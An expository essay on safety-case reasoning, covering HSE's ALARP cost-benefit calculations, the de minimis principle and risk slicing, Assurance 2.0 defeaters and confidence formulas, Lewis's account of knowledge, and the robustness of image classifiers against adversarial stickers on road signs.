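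Companies must still take any reasonably practicable precaution when a risk is below the lower limit, although HSE would not usually ask them for more. In the late 1990s, the average person in Great Britain had about a 1 in 1.5 million chance per year of dying from a gas explosion, gas fire or carbon monoxide poisoning. HSE nevertheless took action against landlords who skipped safety checks on gas heating. The checks were cheap, and those landlords' tenants faced a higher risk than average. Even the average risk amounts to nearly 40 deaths a year in a population of 57 million.

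### How much to spend on preventing an explosion

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year. An explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. HSE multiplies the number of casualties of each kind by the monetary value of one such casualty (at 2003 prices), the yearly probability of an explosion and the number of years.

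| Harm | Calculation | Benefit of prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 × £1,336,800 × 10⁻⁵ × 25 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injuries | 40 × £207,200 × 10⁻⁵ × 25 | £2,072 |
| Serious injuries | 100 × £20,500 × 10⁻⁵ × 25 | £512 |
| Slight injuries | 200 × £300 × 10⁻⁵ × 25 | £15 |
| Total | | £9,283 |

HSE then allows for gross disproportion by multiplying the total by a factor, which it thinks is unlikely to be more than 10 here. The company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk of explosion. It would have to install a £50,000 relief valve that did this, although the valve costs more than five times its expected benefit. It could refuse to build a £200,000 blast wall, which costs over 21 times the benefit.

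The decision not to build the wall depends heavily on the estimated chance of an explosion. If the true chance were three times as high, the benefit would be about £27,850 and the wall would cost only seven times that, so the company would have to build it. HSE warns that figures used in such calculations may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. It is not convinced by a refusal to adopt a safety measure if an error of that size would reverse the decision.

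The size of the factor is also a matter of judgment. HSE has no formula for it and knows of no court ruling that settles how the factor should grow with the risk. HSE holds that it should reflect how many people could die at once, because the public is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. A company and a regulator could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the wall.

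Probability matters even when the stakes make a precaution seem obvious. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says that spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. Using the checklist's value for a death, a factor of 10 and a 25-year lifetime, that is true only if the chance of an explosion is above about 1 in 50,000 a year. At one in a million a year, the company would have to spend at most about £50,000.

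Cheap precautions remain necessary even at very low probabilities. If the chemical plant had a one in a million chance of exploding each year, the spending limit would fall to about £9,300. The company would still have to fit a £500 alarm that prevented the explosion. A rule that ignored every risk below one in 100,000 per year would let the company leave the alarm out.

### Risks too small to consider

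The de minimis principle is the rule that people may disregard risks below some very low probability. It is appealing in practice because nobody has time to analyse every danger. HSE says that making companies formally address every hazard would be an excessive and largely useless burden, so it asks them to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm. It doesn't exclude any of these causes for low probability alone. Whether a company has to consider a foreseeable but unlikely event, such as an earthquake, depends on the event's consequences.

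Smith has a different reason for wanting such a principle. In an example he takes from Dylan Balfour, someone is choosing between two supermarkets. The route to one passes diplomatic buildings, which slightly raises the chance of colliding with an envoy's car. The collision would keep the envoy from vital negotiations and so cause a nuclear war. Suppose the extra chance of this is one in 10¹⁵ and the war would kill eight billion people. The expected loss is 8 × 10⁻⁶ deaths, worth about £11 at HSE's value for a death. That could easily outweigh a saving on groceries, yet it seems absurd to choose a supermarket for that reason.

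A court would probably call the war far-fetched and ignore it. But "far-fetched" depends on a reasonable person's judgment, and a safety case needs a test that different reviewers will apply in the same way. A fixed probability cutoff, such as one in a million per year, seems to be one.

Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a theory of how people ought to decide should not include a de minimis threshold. Either following the threshold means ignoring things that should not be ignored, even a person's certain death, or people with ordinary limits on their time and information cannot use it. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, trace the difficulty to the choice between applying the threshold locally, to one risk at a time, and globally, to all risks together.

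### Cutting a large risk into slices

A local threshold fails because people can divide a risk as finely as they like. Suppose a regulator ignores anything below one in a million per year, and a plant has a one in a thousand chance per year of releasing a lethal gas. The operator lists 2,000 different ways in which the release could begin, each equally likely and no two of which can happen together. Each has a probability of

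10⁻³ ÷ 2,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year,

which is below the threshold. The operator could therefore ignore all of them and leave the release out of the safety case. In general, a risk with probability P disappears below a threshold t if someone divides it into more than P/t equal slices.

This can happen without dishonesty. An engineer who reports the same release per hour instead of per year gets a figure of about 10⁻⁷, because a year has 8,760 hours. Dividing the risk among potential victims can hide even a certain death. In a version of Pritchard's deadly lottery with two million players, one is sure to die, but each has a one in two million chance of dying. Organisers who applied the threshold to each player separately would ignore that death.

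The obvious reply is to add up the slices before comparing them with the threshold. HSE tells companies to assess risk as a whole, rather than one hazard, period or location at a time. It does allow slicing to find where a precaution is justified. If a precaution would cost too much across a whole railway, for example, the operator must still check whether it is worthwhile at the most dangerous places.

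However, to add up all the risks, the operator has to assess the small ones that the principle was supposed to let them ignore. And if the total includes everything that might kill someone, it will never be below the threshold. HSE puts a person's background risk of death at about one in a hundred per year, averaged over a lifetime, which is 10,000 times one in a million.

Regulators can compromise by deciding in advance what to count together. For the limit on accidents that kill 50 or more people, HSE counts all the chemical plants and stores that one company controls on one site as a single activity. A pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods also counts as one. This prevents operators from meeting the limit by splitting an activity into smaller parts. But a thousand similar sites could each stay below the limit while their combined risk was a thousand times that of one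 site, so someone also has to add up the risks across sites. When many companies deploy the same product separately, someone has to add up the risks across those companies too.

*On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle* (Aven and Seif, 2022) defends the principle as a useful perspective for practical risk analysis. It is useful for deciding what to analyse first. One could also demand strong evidence that a risk's probability is low before ignoring it. That would exclude many estimates that nobody can check, but it wouldn't prevent slicing, because an operator can divide a well-understood risk as easily as a poorly understood one.

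Smith's abnormality threshold avoids the slicing problem. A decision-maker may leave out the states of the world above the threshold and work out the expected value of each option from the rest. Smith's measure of abnormality obeys the rule

abnormality of (A or B) = the lower of the abnormality of A and the abnormality of B.

A release that could begin in 2,000 ways is therefore exactly as abnormal as the most normal of those ways. If the operator has to consider the release as a whole, at least one of the 2,000 ways is also not abnormal enough to ignore.

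Under the same rule, abnormal events don't add up. Suppose a plant has 2,000 parts, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of breaking in a given year, and each break is abnormal enough to ignore. The chance that at least one part breaks is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. But "some part breaks" is no more normal than the most normal single break, so the operator could ignore that possibility too. Smith also permits people to use ordinary expected value instead, but a safety rule that made counting these breaks optional would be of little use.

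Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that Smith's theory lets people ignore very severe dangers, such as high levels of radioactive radon gas in building materials. Smith answers that this depends on the evidence. A clean test of a particular batch would make a high radon level in that batch abnormal, but knowing that levels are low on average would not. He accepts that it is sometimes permissible to ignore even extreme catastrophes, as in the shopping example.

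Their objection about free precautions is more relevant to the oil spill. If two options are equally good except that one is worse in some abnormal state, someone who ignores that state has no reason to prefer the better option. Smith suggests breaking such ties by ordinary expected value, which takes every state into account, so the engineers would have to stop the oil. But if a precaution costs even £1 and helps only in ignored states, there is no longer a tie, and under the theory people may skip it however many lives it might save. Under the Privy Council's test, the engineers would have to spend the £1 if the risk was real.

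### Closeness and relevance

How close a failure is depends on the system and its surroundings. Whether a company has to address it, which one could call the failure's relevance, also depends on how much harm it would do and what prevention would cost. Some philosophers think stakes affect knowledge in a similar way, so that someone with more to lose must rule out more ways they could be wrong before they count as knowing.

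HSE's policy on old plants shows that the duty to prevent a failure doesn't depend only on how easily it could happen. A device that prevents a pipe from bursting may be cheap to include in a new plant but very expensive to add to an old one, which may also have only a few years left to run. HSE accepts that the owner of the old plant may not have to install it. The pipe could burst just as easily in either plant, but only the builder of the new one has to prevent it. If the price of the device later fell by 90%, the owner of the old plant might have to install it too, although the pipe would be no closer to bursting.

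*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* gives another reason not to let closeness decide how much to spend. Two dangers may be equally probable, but the more distant one may be slightly more harmful. Ranking dangers by closeness may then put the more harmful one second, and doing this over many decisions would make the world worse.

Relevance also has a weakness, because a wrong probability distorts the cost calculation, as it did for the second link on an aircraft. If the chemical company had estimated the chance of an explosion a hundred times too low, its spending limit would have been about £930. An inspector who noticed that only one valve prevented an explosion would have had reason to question that estimate.

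## Assurance arguments that must leave no credible doubt

HSE rejects a company's reasons for leaving out a safety measure if a plausible error in the figures would reverse the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby apply a similar test to every step of a safety case. In their method, Assurance 2.0, a case is good enough only if it is indefeasible. The developers must have looked for doubts and answered them thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision.

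The term "indefeasible" comes from epistemology, the theory of knowledge. An indefeasible case may still contain doubts, as long as the developers know about them and have good reason to think the doubts would not change the decision. Developers can use this standard to decide when to stop work on the case.

### Arguments without gaps

Assurance 2.0 arranges a safety case as a tree. The top claim says in what sense the system is safe, subclaims support it, and evidence supports the lowest claims. Each step must be deductive, meaning that true subclaims guarantee the parent claim. In many safety cases, the subclaims only strongly suggest the parent claim. Bloomfield and Rushby object that this leaves a gap that may hide a safety flaw.

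Developers close gaps in an argument with side-claims, which state the conditions under which a step is valid. If a developer argues that a plant is safe because it controls each of twelve hazards, the side-claim is that there are no other hazards and that the twelve cause no new problems when they occur together. The evidence for this might be that engineers diligently followed a well-accepted method of hazard analysis.

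The control program that crashes if two signals arrive within the same microsecond can serve as an example. Suppose it runs the cooling pumps of a chemical reactor. The developer claims that it has no timing flaw, and offers as evidence a log of 1,000 days without a crash. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure, which goes back to the codebreaking work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing in the Second World War, is

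weight of evidence = log (P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false))

With the timing flaw, the program crashes about once in five million days, so the chance of 1,000 clean days is 0.9998. Without the flaw, the chance is 1, if nothing else can crash the program. Dividing the second chance by the first gives a ratio of 1.0002, whose logarithm is almost zero, so 1,000 clean days are almost no evidence that the flaw is absent. Suppose engineers instead use a tool that checks the program for every possible spacing of the signals. If the tool passes every sound program but only one flawed program in a hundred, a pass has a ratio of 100 and a weight of 2 (the base-10 logarithm of the ratio). Another 1,000 clean days would add almost nothing, because they are expected with or without the flaw.

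Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish what the evidence measures from what people want to conclude from it. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted the bullet holes in aircraft returning from combat. It found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to justify armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that the count left out the aircraft that had not come back. Those had probably been hit in the engines, so the armour belonged there. The developer of the control program would make a similar mistake by concluding from the absence of crashes so far that a crash is impossible.

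### How developers deal with a doubt

A reviewer who doubts any part of the argument attaches the doubt to that part of the tree. The doubt may be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Until someone investigates the doubt, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that claim, up to the top of the tree.

Investigators either dismiss the doubt or refine it into a more specific defeater. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish undercutting from rebutting defeaters. An undercutting defeater challenges the link between the evidence and the claim, for example "the log would look the same if the program had a timing flaw". A rebutting defeater offers evidence against the claim, for example "the program crashed in a simulator when both signals arrived together".

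| Status of the defeater | What has happened | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Nobody has finished investigating it | The claim and everything above it are unsupported |
| Sustained | The investigation confirms it | The developers must change the argument, and perhaps the system |
| Addressed | The developers have made those changes | The defeater stays in the file as a comment |
| Refuted | The investigation shows that it is false | The claim regains its support, and the record remains |
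| Residual | The developers accept it because the risk is small enough | Assessors disregard it, but the developers must justify this |

A sustained defeater makes a claim unsupported rather than false. If the log contains no information about timing, it does not follow that the program will crash.

A defeater can have defeaters of its own. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, give the example of an electrician who has installed a light. The case for the light rests on the bulb, the switch and the wiring all being OK, and on a side-claim that nothing else matters. A critic raises the defeater that the light may work now but fail soon, because any of the three parts could wear out. Evidence that the bulb is a long-lasting LED refutes the part about the bulb. But nobody has looked into the switch or the wiring, so the defeater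 remains open and the top claim is still unsupported. The electrician has to extend the case to cover future failures, and can then mark the defeater as addressed.

Recording doubts and their answers is useful because people who build a safety case tend to notice evidence in its favour. Developers who have to do this for their own work are less likely to fool themselves, and many of an assessor's questions may already be answered in the record.

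Some engineers build the whole case out of defeaters, a method that Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein call eliminative argumentation. It develops Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal to establish a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. The engineer starts from the claim "the system is unsafe", lists everything that would make it true, and refutes each item. Engineers have used the method for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

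The conclusion is only as reliable as the list of cases behind it. Suppose a system has two computers, either of which can do the job alone. An engineer might check only that the system is safe when either computer works alone. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the engineer must also check the case where both work, because the computers might interfere with each other.

### Doubts that developers may accept

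Developers cannot refute every defeater. For example, a system may withstand the failure of one sensor, and experience may show that this is enough, but two sensors could still fail. To accept such a doubt as residual, developers must show that the likelihood of having misjudged it, combined with the worst possible consequences, is below a threshold of concern. Bloomfield and Rushby use four grades.

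| Grade | Meaning | May it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt exceeds the threshold | No |
| Minor | A single doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Only if the developers keep the total manageable |
| Manageable | A class of minor doubts whose number and combined severity are below the threshold | Yes |
| Negligible | Many doubts of this kind are below the threshold even when taken together | Yes |

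Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a minor doubt comes from software that analyses a program without running it. The software cannot settle every question about the program, so people have to review the rest, and they make mistakes. Of such doubts, Bloomfield and Rushby write that "10 might be OK, but not 100". If each doubt carried a twentieth of the risk that the threshold allows, ten would add up to half the allowed risk and a hundred to five times the allowed risk.

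If the classes are broad, adding up the doubts within each one prevents a large risk from passing a de minimis threshold by being split into small ones. But the definitions apply the threshold to each class separately. Three classes that each carried 40 per cent of the permitted risk would all pass, even though together they would exceed the limit, so someone also has to add up the risk across classes.

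### What makes a doubt credible

Bloomfield and Rushby do not give a test for whether a doubt is credible, so two reviewers could disagree about whether the same case is indefeasible. In 2020 they wrote that a case is not indefeasible if there may be doubts its developers do not know about. Taken literally, this excludes every case, because there may always be a doubt nobody has thought of. They later required only confidence that no such doubt remains.

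They also wrote that a case is not indefeasible if the developers know of a doubt but have not consciously dealt with it. This condition is much easier to apply. TEPCO's 2008 study, which suggested that a tsunami could rise above the main site, would have been an open defeater in any safety case for Fukushima Daiichi. The company would have had to refute it or change the plant.

Philosophers face a similar question when they ask which possibilities of error a person must rule out to know something. *Elusive knowledge* (Lewis, 1996) begins with a dilemma. It sounds contradictory to say that someone knows a program will not crash but has not ruled out that it will. Yet if knowledge required ruling out every possible error, including elaborate conspiracies, people would know almost nothing. Lewis's solution is that a person knows P if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which P is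 false, except those that the people discussing the person's knowledge are properly ignoring.

A person's evidence eliminates a possibility only if their experiences or memories would have been different had that possibility been actual. The clean log does not eliminate the timing flaw, because a flawed program could have produced the same log. The reviewer can therefore know that the program will not crash only if they can properly ignore the flaw. We can apply four of Lewis's rules for deciding this to one defeater, "both signals may arrive within the same microsecond and crash the program".

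Under Lewis's rule of actuality, we may never ignore what is actually the case. If the program will crash next March, the reviewer does not know that it won't, however careful the review was. Nobody can use this rule to predict the crash, just as the driller could not use the modal account to find out whether the wall contained asbestos. But the rule also covers facts people could check now. If the code contains the flaw, a reviewer who assumes the flaw is absent lacks knowledge, even if the assumption seems reasonable.

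Under the rule of belief, we may not ignore a possibility that the person believes, or ought to believe, to a high enough degree. How high depends on the stakes. The chance of a crash is one in five million per day, or about one in 700 over twenty years. That may be low enough to ignore for a program that runs a garden fountain, but even a much smaller chance would matter for one that cools a reactor near a town. Because the rule includes what a person ought to believe, it also applies to a developer who overlooked the problem but had a timing diagram that made it obvious.

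High stakes do not make every possibility relevant. Lewis thinks the jurors in a murder trial may ignore the possibility that a marvellously well-trained dog fired the shot, but not if the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog trainer.

Under the rule of resemblance, if another rule forbids us to ignore one possibility, we may not ignore a second that saliently resembles it. Any two pairs of arrival times within the ten-second window closely resemble each other. One pair will actually occur each day, so we may not ignore it, and we therefore may not ignore the others, including those that cause a crash. Lewis uses the same reasoning to explain why nobody knows that a lottery ticket will lose, whatever the odds. The timing flaw would therefore stay relevant if the window were ten hours instead of ten seconds, although a crash would be 3,600 times less likely. An engineer could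 weaken the resemblance by adding the delay circuit, because a crash would then also require a broken circuit.

The rule of resemblance applies even to the fountain, so its owner does not know that the program will never crash. The owner can still reasonably switch the fountain on, because a crash would do little harm. A possibility can therefore be relevant to what someone knows without being important enough to prevent.

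Resemblance is a loose test. Lewis concedes that enough small steps of resemblance lead from any possibility to any other, so the rule cannot be applied again to the possibilities it has already brought in. Salience also depends on the conversation. In Lewis's example, Bill wastes all his spare cash on gambling, and people who pity him can truly say they know he will never be rich. They can no longer truly say this once someone mentions that he might win the lottery. A safety standard would be poor if its result depended on which subjects came up at a meeting.

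### Why looking for doubts seems to destroy knowledge

Lewis's rule of attention makes this dependence explicit. A possibility becomes relevant as soon as people attend to it, however far-fetched, because they are no longer ignoring it. Once a reviewer asks what would happen if both signals arrived within the same microsecond, the timing defeater is relevant, even if none of the other rules had made it so. If a reviewer suggests, much less plausibly, that a saboteur replaced the program last night, nobody in the room still knows that the program is sound, unless their evidence eliminates sabotage. Similarly, in Assurance 2.0, attaching a doubt to a claim is enough to make the claim unsupported.

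The result is awkward for anyone who wants developers to search for doubts. A diligent team will lose knowledge each time it thinks of a possibility it cannot eliminate, and it will think of many, while a lazy team that thinks of none will keep what it has. Lewis accepts this, writing of a person clever at inventing far-fetched possibilities: "He would have known more, had he been less imaginative."

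The lazy team's advantage is smaller than it looks. The other rules still apply to possibilities nobody has thought of, so a team that overlooks a real timing flaw does not know the program is sound. Lewis also distinguishes better knowledge from worse. Someone who looks around a study without seeing the cat may know it is not there. Someone who has also searched the closed desk drawers knows this better, because their knowledge depends less on ignoring possibilities and is more likely to survive if somebody asks about the drawers. A diligent team that eliminates most of the doubts it raises has better knowledge in the same sense.

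Doubts that the team raises but cannot eliminate are harder to deal with. Assurance 2.0 allows developers to accept some of them as residual, but Lewis does not have this category. On his account, people cannot truly say they know a system won't fail while they are discussing a way it could fail that their evidence does not eliminate. Lewis considers a critic who would amend his definition of knowledge to exempt possibilities we could properly have ignored, even if we are now discussing them. He resists because his rule that we cannot properly ignore what we are attending to helps him explain why sceptical arguments seem so hard to answer. A safety reviewer does not need that explanation and can adopt the critic's version. The reviewer could then still ignore a saboteur whom someone had merely mentioned, unless there was a reason to take the possibility seriously, such as a broken lock on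 the server room.

The amended rules suggest a workable test. A doubt is credible if someone can point to a mechanism or evidence for it, and if it is probable enough to matter given the stakes. The timing defeater is credible for the reactor because an engineer can show where in the code the crash would happen. Reviewers must still judge the probability, but they could at least say what they disagree about.

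Lewis also gives a reason not to worry too much about the word "know". When defence counsel raises a far-fetched possibility, he writes, the jurors' main questions are how strongly to believe in the defendant's guilt and whether to vote to convict. A board deciding whether to deploy a system is in the same position. It can accept a residual doubt that would not change its decision, even if that doubt prevents anyone from knowing that the system will never fail.

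### A thousand small doubts

Several small doubts might together change a decision that none of them would change alone. If a safety case needs all n of its subclaims to be true, the subclaims are independent, and the developers give each a probability of 0.999, then the probability that all of them are true is 0.999ⁿ.

| Number of subclaims | If they are independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
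|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.999 |

The lowest figure comes from adding up the doubts, and is correct if no two subclaims can be false together. The highest applies if the subclaims are either all true or all false, perhaps because they all rely on one piece of test equipment. In a case with 1,000 subclaims, a reviewer who knows the confidence in each one therefore knows almost nothing about the confidence in the whole case until someone works out how the subclaims depend on one another.

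To reach 0.95 confidence with 1,000 independent subclaims, the developers would have to reduce the doubt about each to roughly one in 20,000. It is hard to see how anyone could judge a claim such as "the requirements are complete" that precisely.

A confidence of 0.37 means there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one subclaim is false. This is not the chance that the system will fail, because a false subclaim may not be dangerous. The formula from Ord and colleagues separates the chance of a flaw in the argument from the chance of harm given a flaw. Suppose the limit on harm is 10⁻⁷ per year. With a 63 per cent chance of a flaw, the yearly chance of harm given a flaw can be at most about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. With 100 subclaims, the chance of a flaw is only 9.5 per cent, so the yearly chance of harm given a flaw could be as high as 10⁻⁶. Developers who rely on a very long argument therefore need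 a system that is safe even if part of the argument is wrong.

### Whether closeness to error adds up

In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson argues that closeness to error does not build up the way probability does. His argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, starts from ordinary talk about danger. Suppose someone was safe from being shot by X, by Y, by Z and by anybody else. It seems to follow that they were safe from being shot. This does follow if "safe" means that the event happens in no close world, because any world in which the person was shot is one in which X, Y, Z or somebody else shot them, and no such world is close. It would not follow if "safe" meant that the risk was small, because several small risks can add up to a large one.

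Williamson applies the same reasoning to beliefs. If engineers could not easily have been wrong about any of 1,000 subclaims, and they competently derive the top claim from all of them, then they could not easily have been wrong about the top claim either. They may know it even though its probability is only 0.37. Assurance 2.0 follows a similar principle when checking a case's logic, because true subclaims in a deductive argument guarantee a true conclusion, however many there are. It adds up doubts only in a separate calculation of confidence.

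Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio use objective chance to challenge this view. Their argument about falling marbles also applies to valves. Suppose 5,000 engineers each believe that their own valve will work this year, and each valve has an independent 0.001 chance of sticking. The chance that at least one sticks is over 99 per cent. If a high chance makes an event close, at least one engineer does not know that their valve will work, even if every valve does work. But the engineers all have the same evidence, so it would be arbitrary if only some of them knew. It would also be odd if none did, since an equally careful engineer with the only such valve in the world might know.

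Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio consider several solutions. One is to allow that people can know something even if they would be wrong in a few close worlds. Each engineer could then know that their own valve will work, but people could no longer rely on simple reasoning from two things they know. Someone might know that the alarm is ringing, and that they should leave if it rings, without knowing that they should leave. Another solution is to judge closeness separately for each belief, so that what an engineer knows about their own valve depends only on that valve. The engineers would then keep their knowledge, but a manager who combined all 5,000 reports might still not know that every valve will work.

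On Williamson's view, a manager could know that all 5,000 valves will work, even though the chance of this was below 1 per cent. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio object that this breaks the link between knowledge and danger that made epistemic safety attractive. In *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio*, Williamson points out that some of the central difficulties arise for all but the most extreme theories of knowledge. That is a fair defence of his theory against its rivals, but it does not help a manager decide how many spare valves to order.

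The challenge is weaker when the subclaims are about the present. A program already either has a timing flaw or doesn't, so the doubt of 0.001 reflects what the developers don't know rather than a future chance event. All 1,000 subclaims might be true, and the developers' methods might be so good that they could not easily have been wrong about any of them. But a reviewer who has only the file cannot tell this case from one in which a subclaim is false.

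Another example from Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio resembles the reviewer's position. Suzy works through a chain of a million deductions, each with a one in a million chance of a mistake that she would not notice. The chance of at least one mistake is about 63 per cent, but suppose she makes none. If competent deduction always preserves knowledge, Suzy knows her conclusion. John overhears it, knows how often Suzy makes mistakes and cannot check her work. Even if he believes the conclusion, he does not seem to know it. Yet Suzy and John would be right or wrong in exactly the same worlds, so epistemic safety cannot explain the difference.

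Reviewers of long safety cases are usually more like John than Suzy, because they do not repeat all the developers' work. They know roughly how often engineers make mistakes but not whether these engineers made one, so they should add up their doubts about each step. Williamson's approach is more useful for examining a single step. A reviewer who finds that one typing error would have turned a failed test into a pass can ask for a second check without knowing how often such errors occur.

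### Formulas that ignored the shape of the argument

Doubts about subclaims are hard to combine correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby originally offered two formulas, one that multiplied the probabilities of the subclaims and a more cautious one that added the doubts. In August 2025 they added a note to their paper saying they no longer recommended either formula for general use, because the formulas did not account for why subclaims support their parent claim.

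Bloomfield and Rushby had noticed that removing part of an argument raises its calculated confidence, because fewer subclaims are left to doubt. If a developer deleted 900 of 1,000 independent subclaims, the calculated confidence would rise from 0.37 to 0.905, even though the case would have lost most of its support. They relied on the logical check to prevent this, since an argument missing necessary subclaims is no longer deductive.

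Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, replace the formulas with a method that takes account of how the developers have broken down each claim. Bloomfield and Rushby treat subclaims differently according to how independent and diverse they are and how they eliminate concerns about the parent claim. Two analyses of the control program can show why this matters. Suppose each has a one in ten chance of being wrong:

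- If one analysis covers timing and the other covers memory, the case needs both to be right. The chance that at least one is wrong is 19 per cent.
- If both look for the same timing flaw and err independently, the chance that both are wrong is 1 per cent.
- If both look for the same timing flaw but rely on the same model of the hardware, an error in the model could mislead both. The chance that both are wrong could be as high as 10 per cent.

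A formula that only multiplied the two probabilities would give a confidence of 81 per cent in all of these situations.

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence in an assurance argument and got implausible results from every one by altering the inventors' own examples. They concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI, reports that Bloomfield and Rushby expected their method to escape this criticism because they calculate confidence only after judging the argument sound. It adds that even they attached little significance to the absolute figures and used them to make comparisons.

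Researchers are still looking for a better way to calculate confidence in an assurance argument. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes using subjective logic, which records belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately. This lets a developer distinguish a claim with strong evidence on both sides from one that nobody has investigated, whereas a single probability might be 0.5 for both.

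A reviewer can use simple arithmetic to question a developer's figures. If a developer claims 99.9 per cent confidence in a case that needs 1,000 independent subclaims to all be true, the average doubt about each can be no more than about one in a million. The reviewer can pick a few subclaims and ask what evidence would justify so little doubt.

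## An image classifier that a small sticker can fool

A reviewer can object to almost any AI model that a slightly different input might have produced a very different output. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues showed that this happens with road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). They built image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, and put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Most people would have taken the stickers for graffiti, but the classifier under attack labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45". It did so in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames from a moving car.

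Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the classifier and used an algorithm to search for a sticker pattern, in printable colours, that would produce the wrong label from many distances and angles. Engineers call an input altered to cause an error an adversarial input. Ordinary graffiti would almost never form such a pattern, so without an attacker this failure is rare, even though a few stickers are enough to cause it. An attacker who finds a pattern that works can cause the failure at will, so a low error rate in ordinary driving does not show that the classifier is safe from attack.

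Attacks on commercial systems have been less consistent. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that some attacks always worked against certain functions of certain systems, but that the overall success rate was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign's position once they detect it, so fooling them for a few frames may achieve little.

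A regulator might respond by requiring a model to behave the same way on every close input. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) proves that, under plausible assumptions, no useful model can meet this requirement.

### Local and global robustness

A model is locally robust at an input if it behaves the same way on every input within a fixed distance, the tolerance. If d(s, s′) is the distance between inputs s and s′, and ε is the tolerance, then a behaviour is locally robust at s when

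the model shows the behaviour on every s′ with d(s, s′) < ε.

Researchers often measure the distance between two images by the largest change in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). A common tolerance for small photographs is 8/255, or about 0.031.

Local robustness concerns a single input, but a safety case also has to cover inputs that nobody has tested. A behaviour is globally robust if it is locally robust wherever it occurs. For example, the behaviour "labels the image 'stop'" is globally robust if every image with that label keeps it under any change smaller than the tolerance. Hornischer applies the requirement only to realistic images, since random pixels would never reach the model.

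Hornischer's first theorem also requires the permitted inputs to be connected, meaning that gradual changes can turn any one into any other without leaving the permitted set. This is plausible for road signs, because a worker could repaint a stop sign as a speed limit sign one brushstroke at a time, and a photograph of each stage would be realistic. If the inputs are connected, a globally robust behaviour occurs on every permitted input or on none.

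### How robustness spreads from one input to the next

To see why, suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1 instead of images, and the tolerance is 0.1. Suppose also that the model labels 0 "stop" and that this label is globally robust. Every input less than 0.1 away, including 0.05, must then be labeled "stop". The label must be robust at 0.05 too, so 0.10 is also labeled "stop", and then 0.15. After twenty steps of 0.05, the label reaches 1. The inputs between steps are also labeled "stop", because each is within 0.05 of a step.

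The label spreads the same way in both directions from any starting point, so if the model labels even one input "stop", it must label them all "stop". That makes it useless for reading signs. A smaller tolerance only makes the chain longer. With a tolerance of 0.001, the label would reach the other end in 2,000 steps of 0.0005.

A useful classifier has a boundary between classes, and inputs beside that boundary are not robust. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, demonstrate this with a classifier trained on five numbers, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class and 0.7 and 1 in the other. The classifier got all five right and put its boundary at about 0.6946. The nearest training number, 0.7, is about 0.0054 from the boundary, so an engineer who tested only the training numbers would find the classifier robust at any smaller tolerance, even though it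 is not robust at the boundary itself for any tolerance, however small.

Izza and Marques-Silva criticise competitions that test verification software on sampled inputs. Their conclusion that any finding of robustness there must be wrong goes too far, because a finding that the classifier is robust at 0.7 can be correct. Extending that finding to every input would be a mistake, since random tests can easily miss the boundary. At a tolerance of 0.001, the inputs that fail lie in a strip 0.002 wide, and a hundred random inputs between 0 and 1 would all miss it about 82 per cent of the time.

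### Gaps between the permitted inputs

A wide enough gap in the permitted inputs breaks the chain. Suppose that no input between 0.4 and 0.55 reaches the model. The nearest permitted input above 0.4 is 0.15 away, more than the tolerance of 0.1. The model can label everything up to 0.4 "stop" and everything from 0.55 "speed limit", and both labels will be robust. A gap of 0.05 would not break the chain, because it is smaller than the tolerance. In general, the permitted inputs form clusters separated by gaps wider than the tolerance, and a globally robust behaviour occurs either throughout a cluster or nowhere in it.

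But an attacker might use inputs outside the permitted set. An attacker who can change any input by up to 0.1 can move 0.4 up to 0.5 and 0.55 down to 0.45, so the inputs between 0.45 and 0.5 would need both labels. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that if a model has to withstand every change within the tolerance, inputs with different robust labels must be more than twice the tolerance apart.

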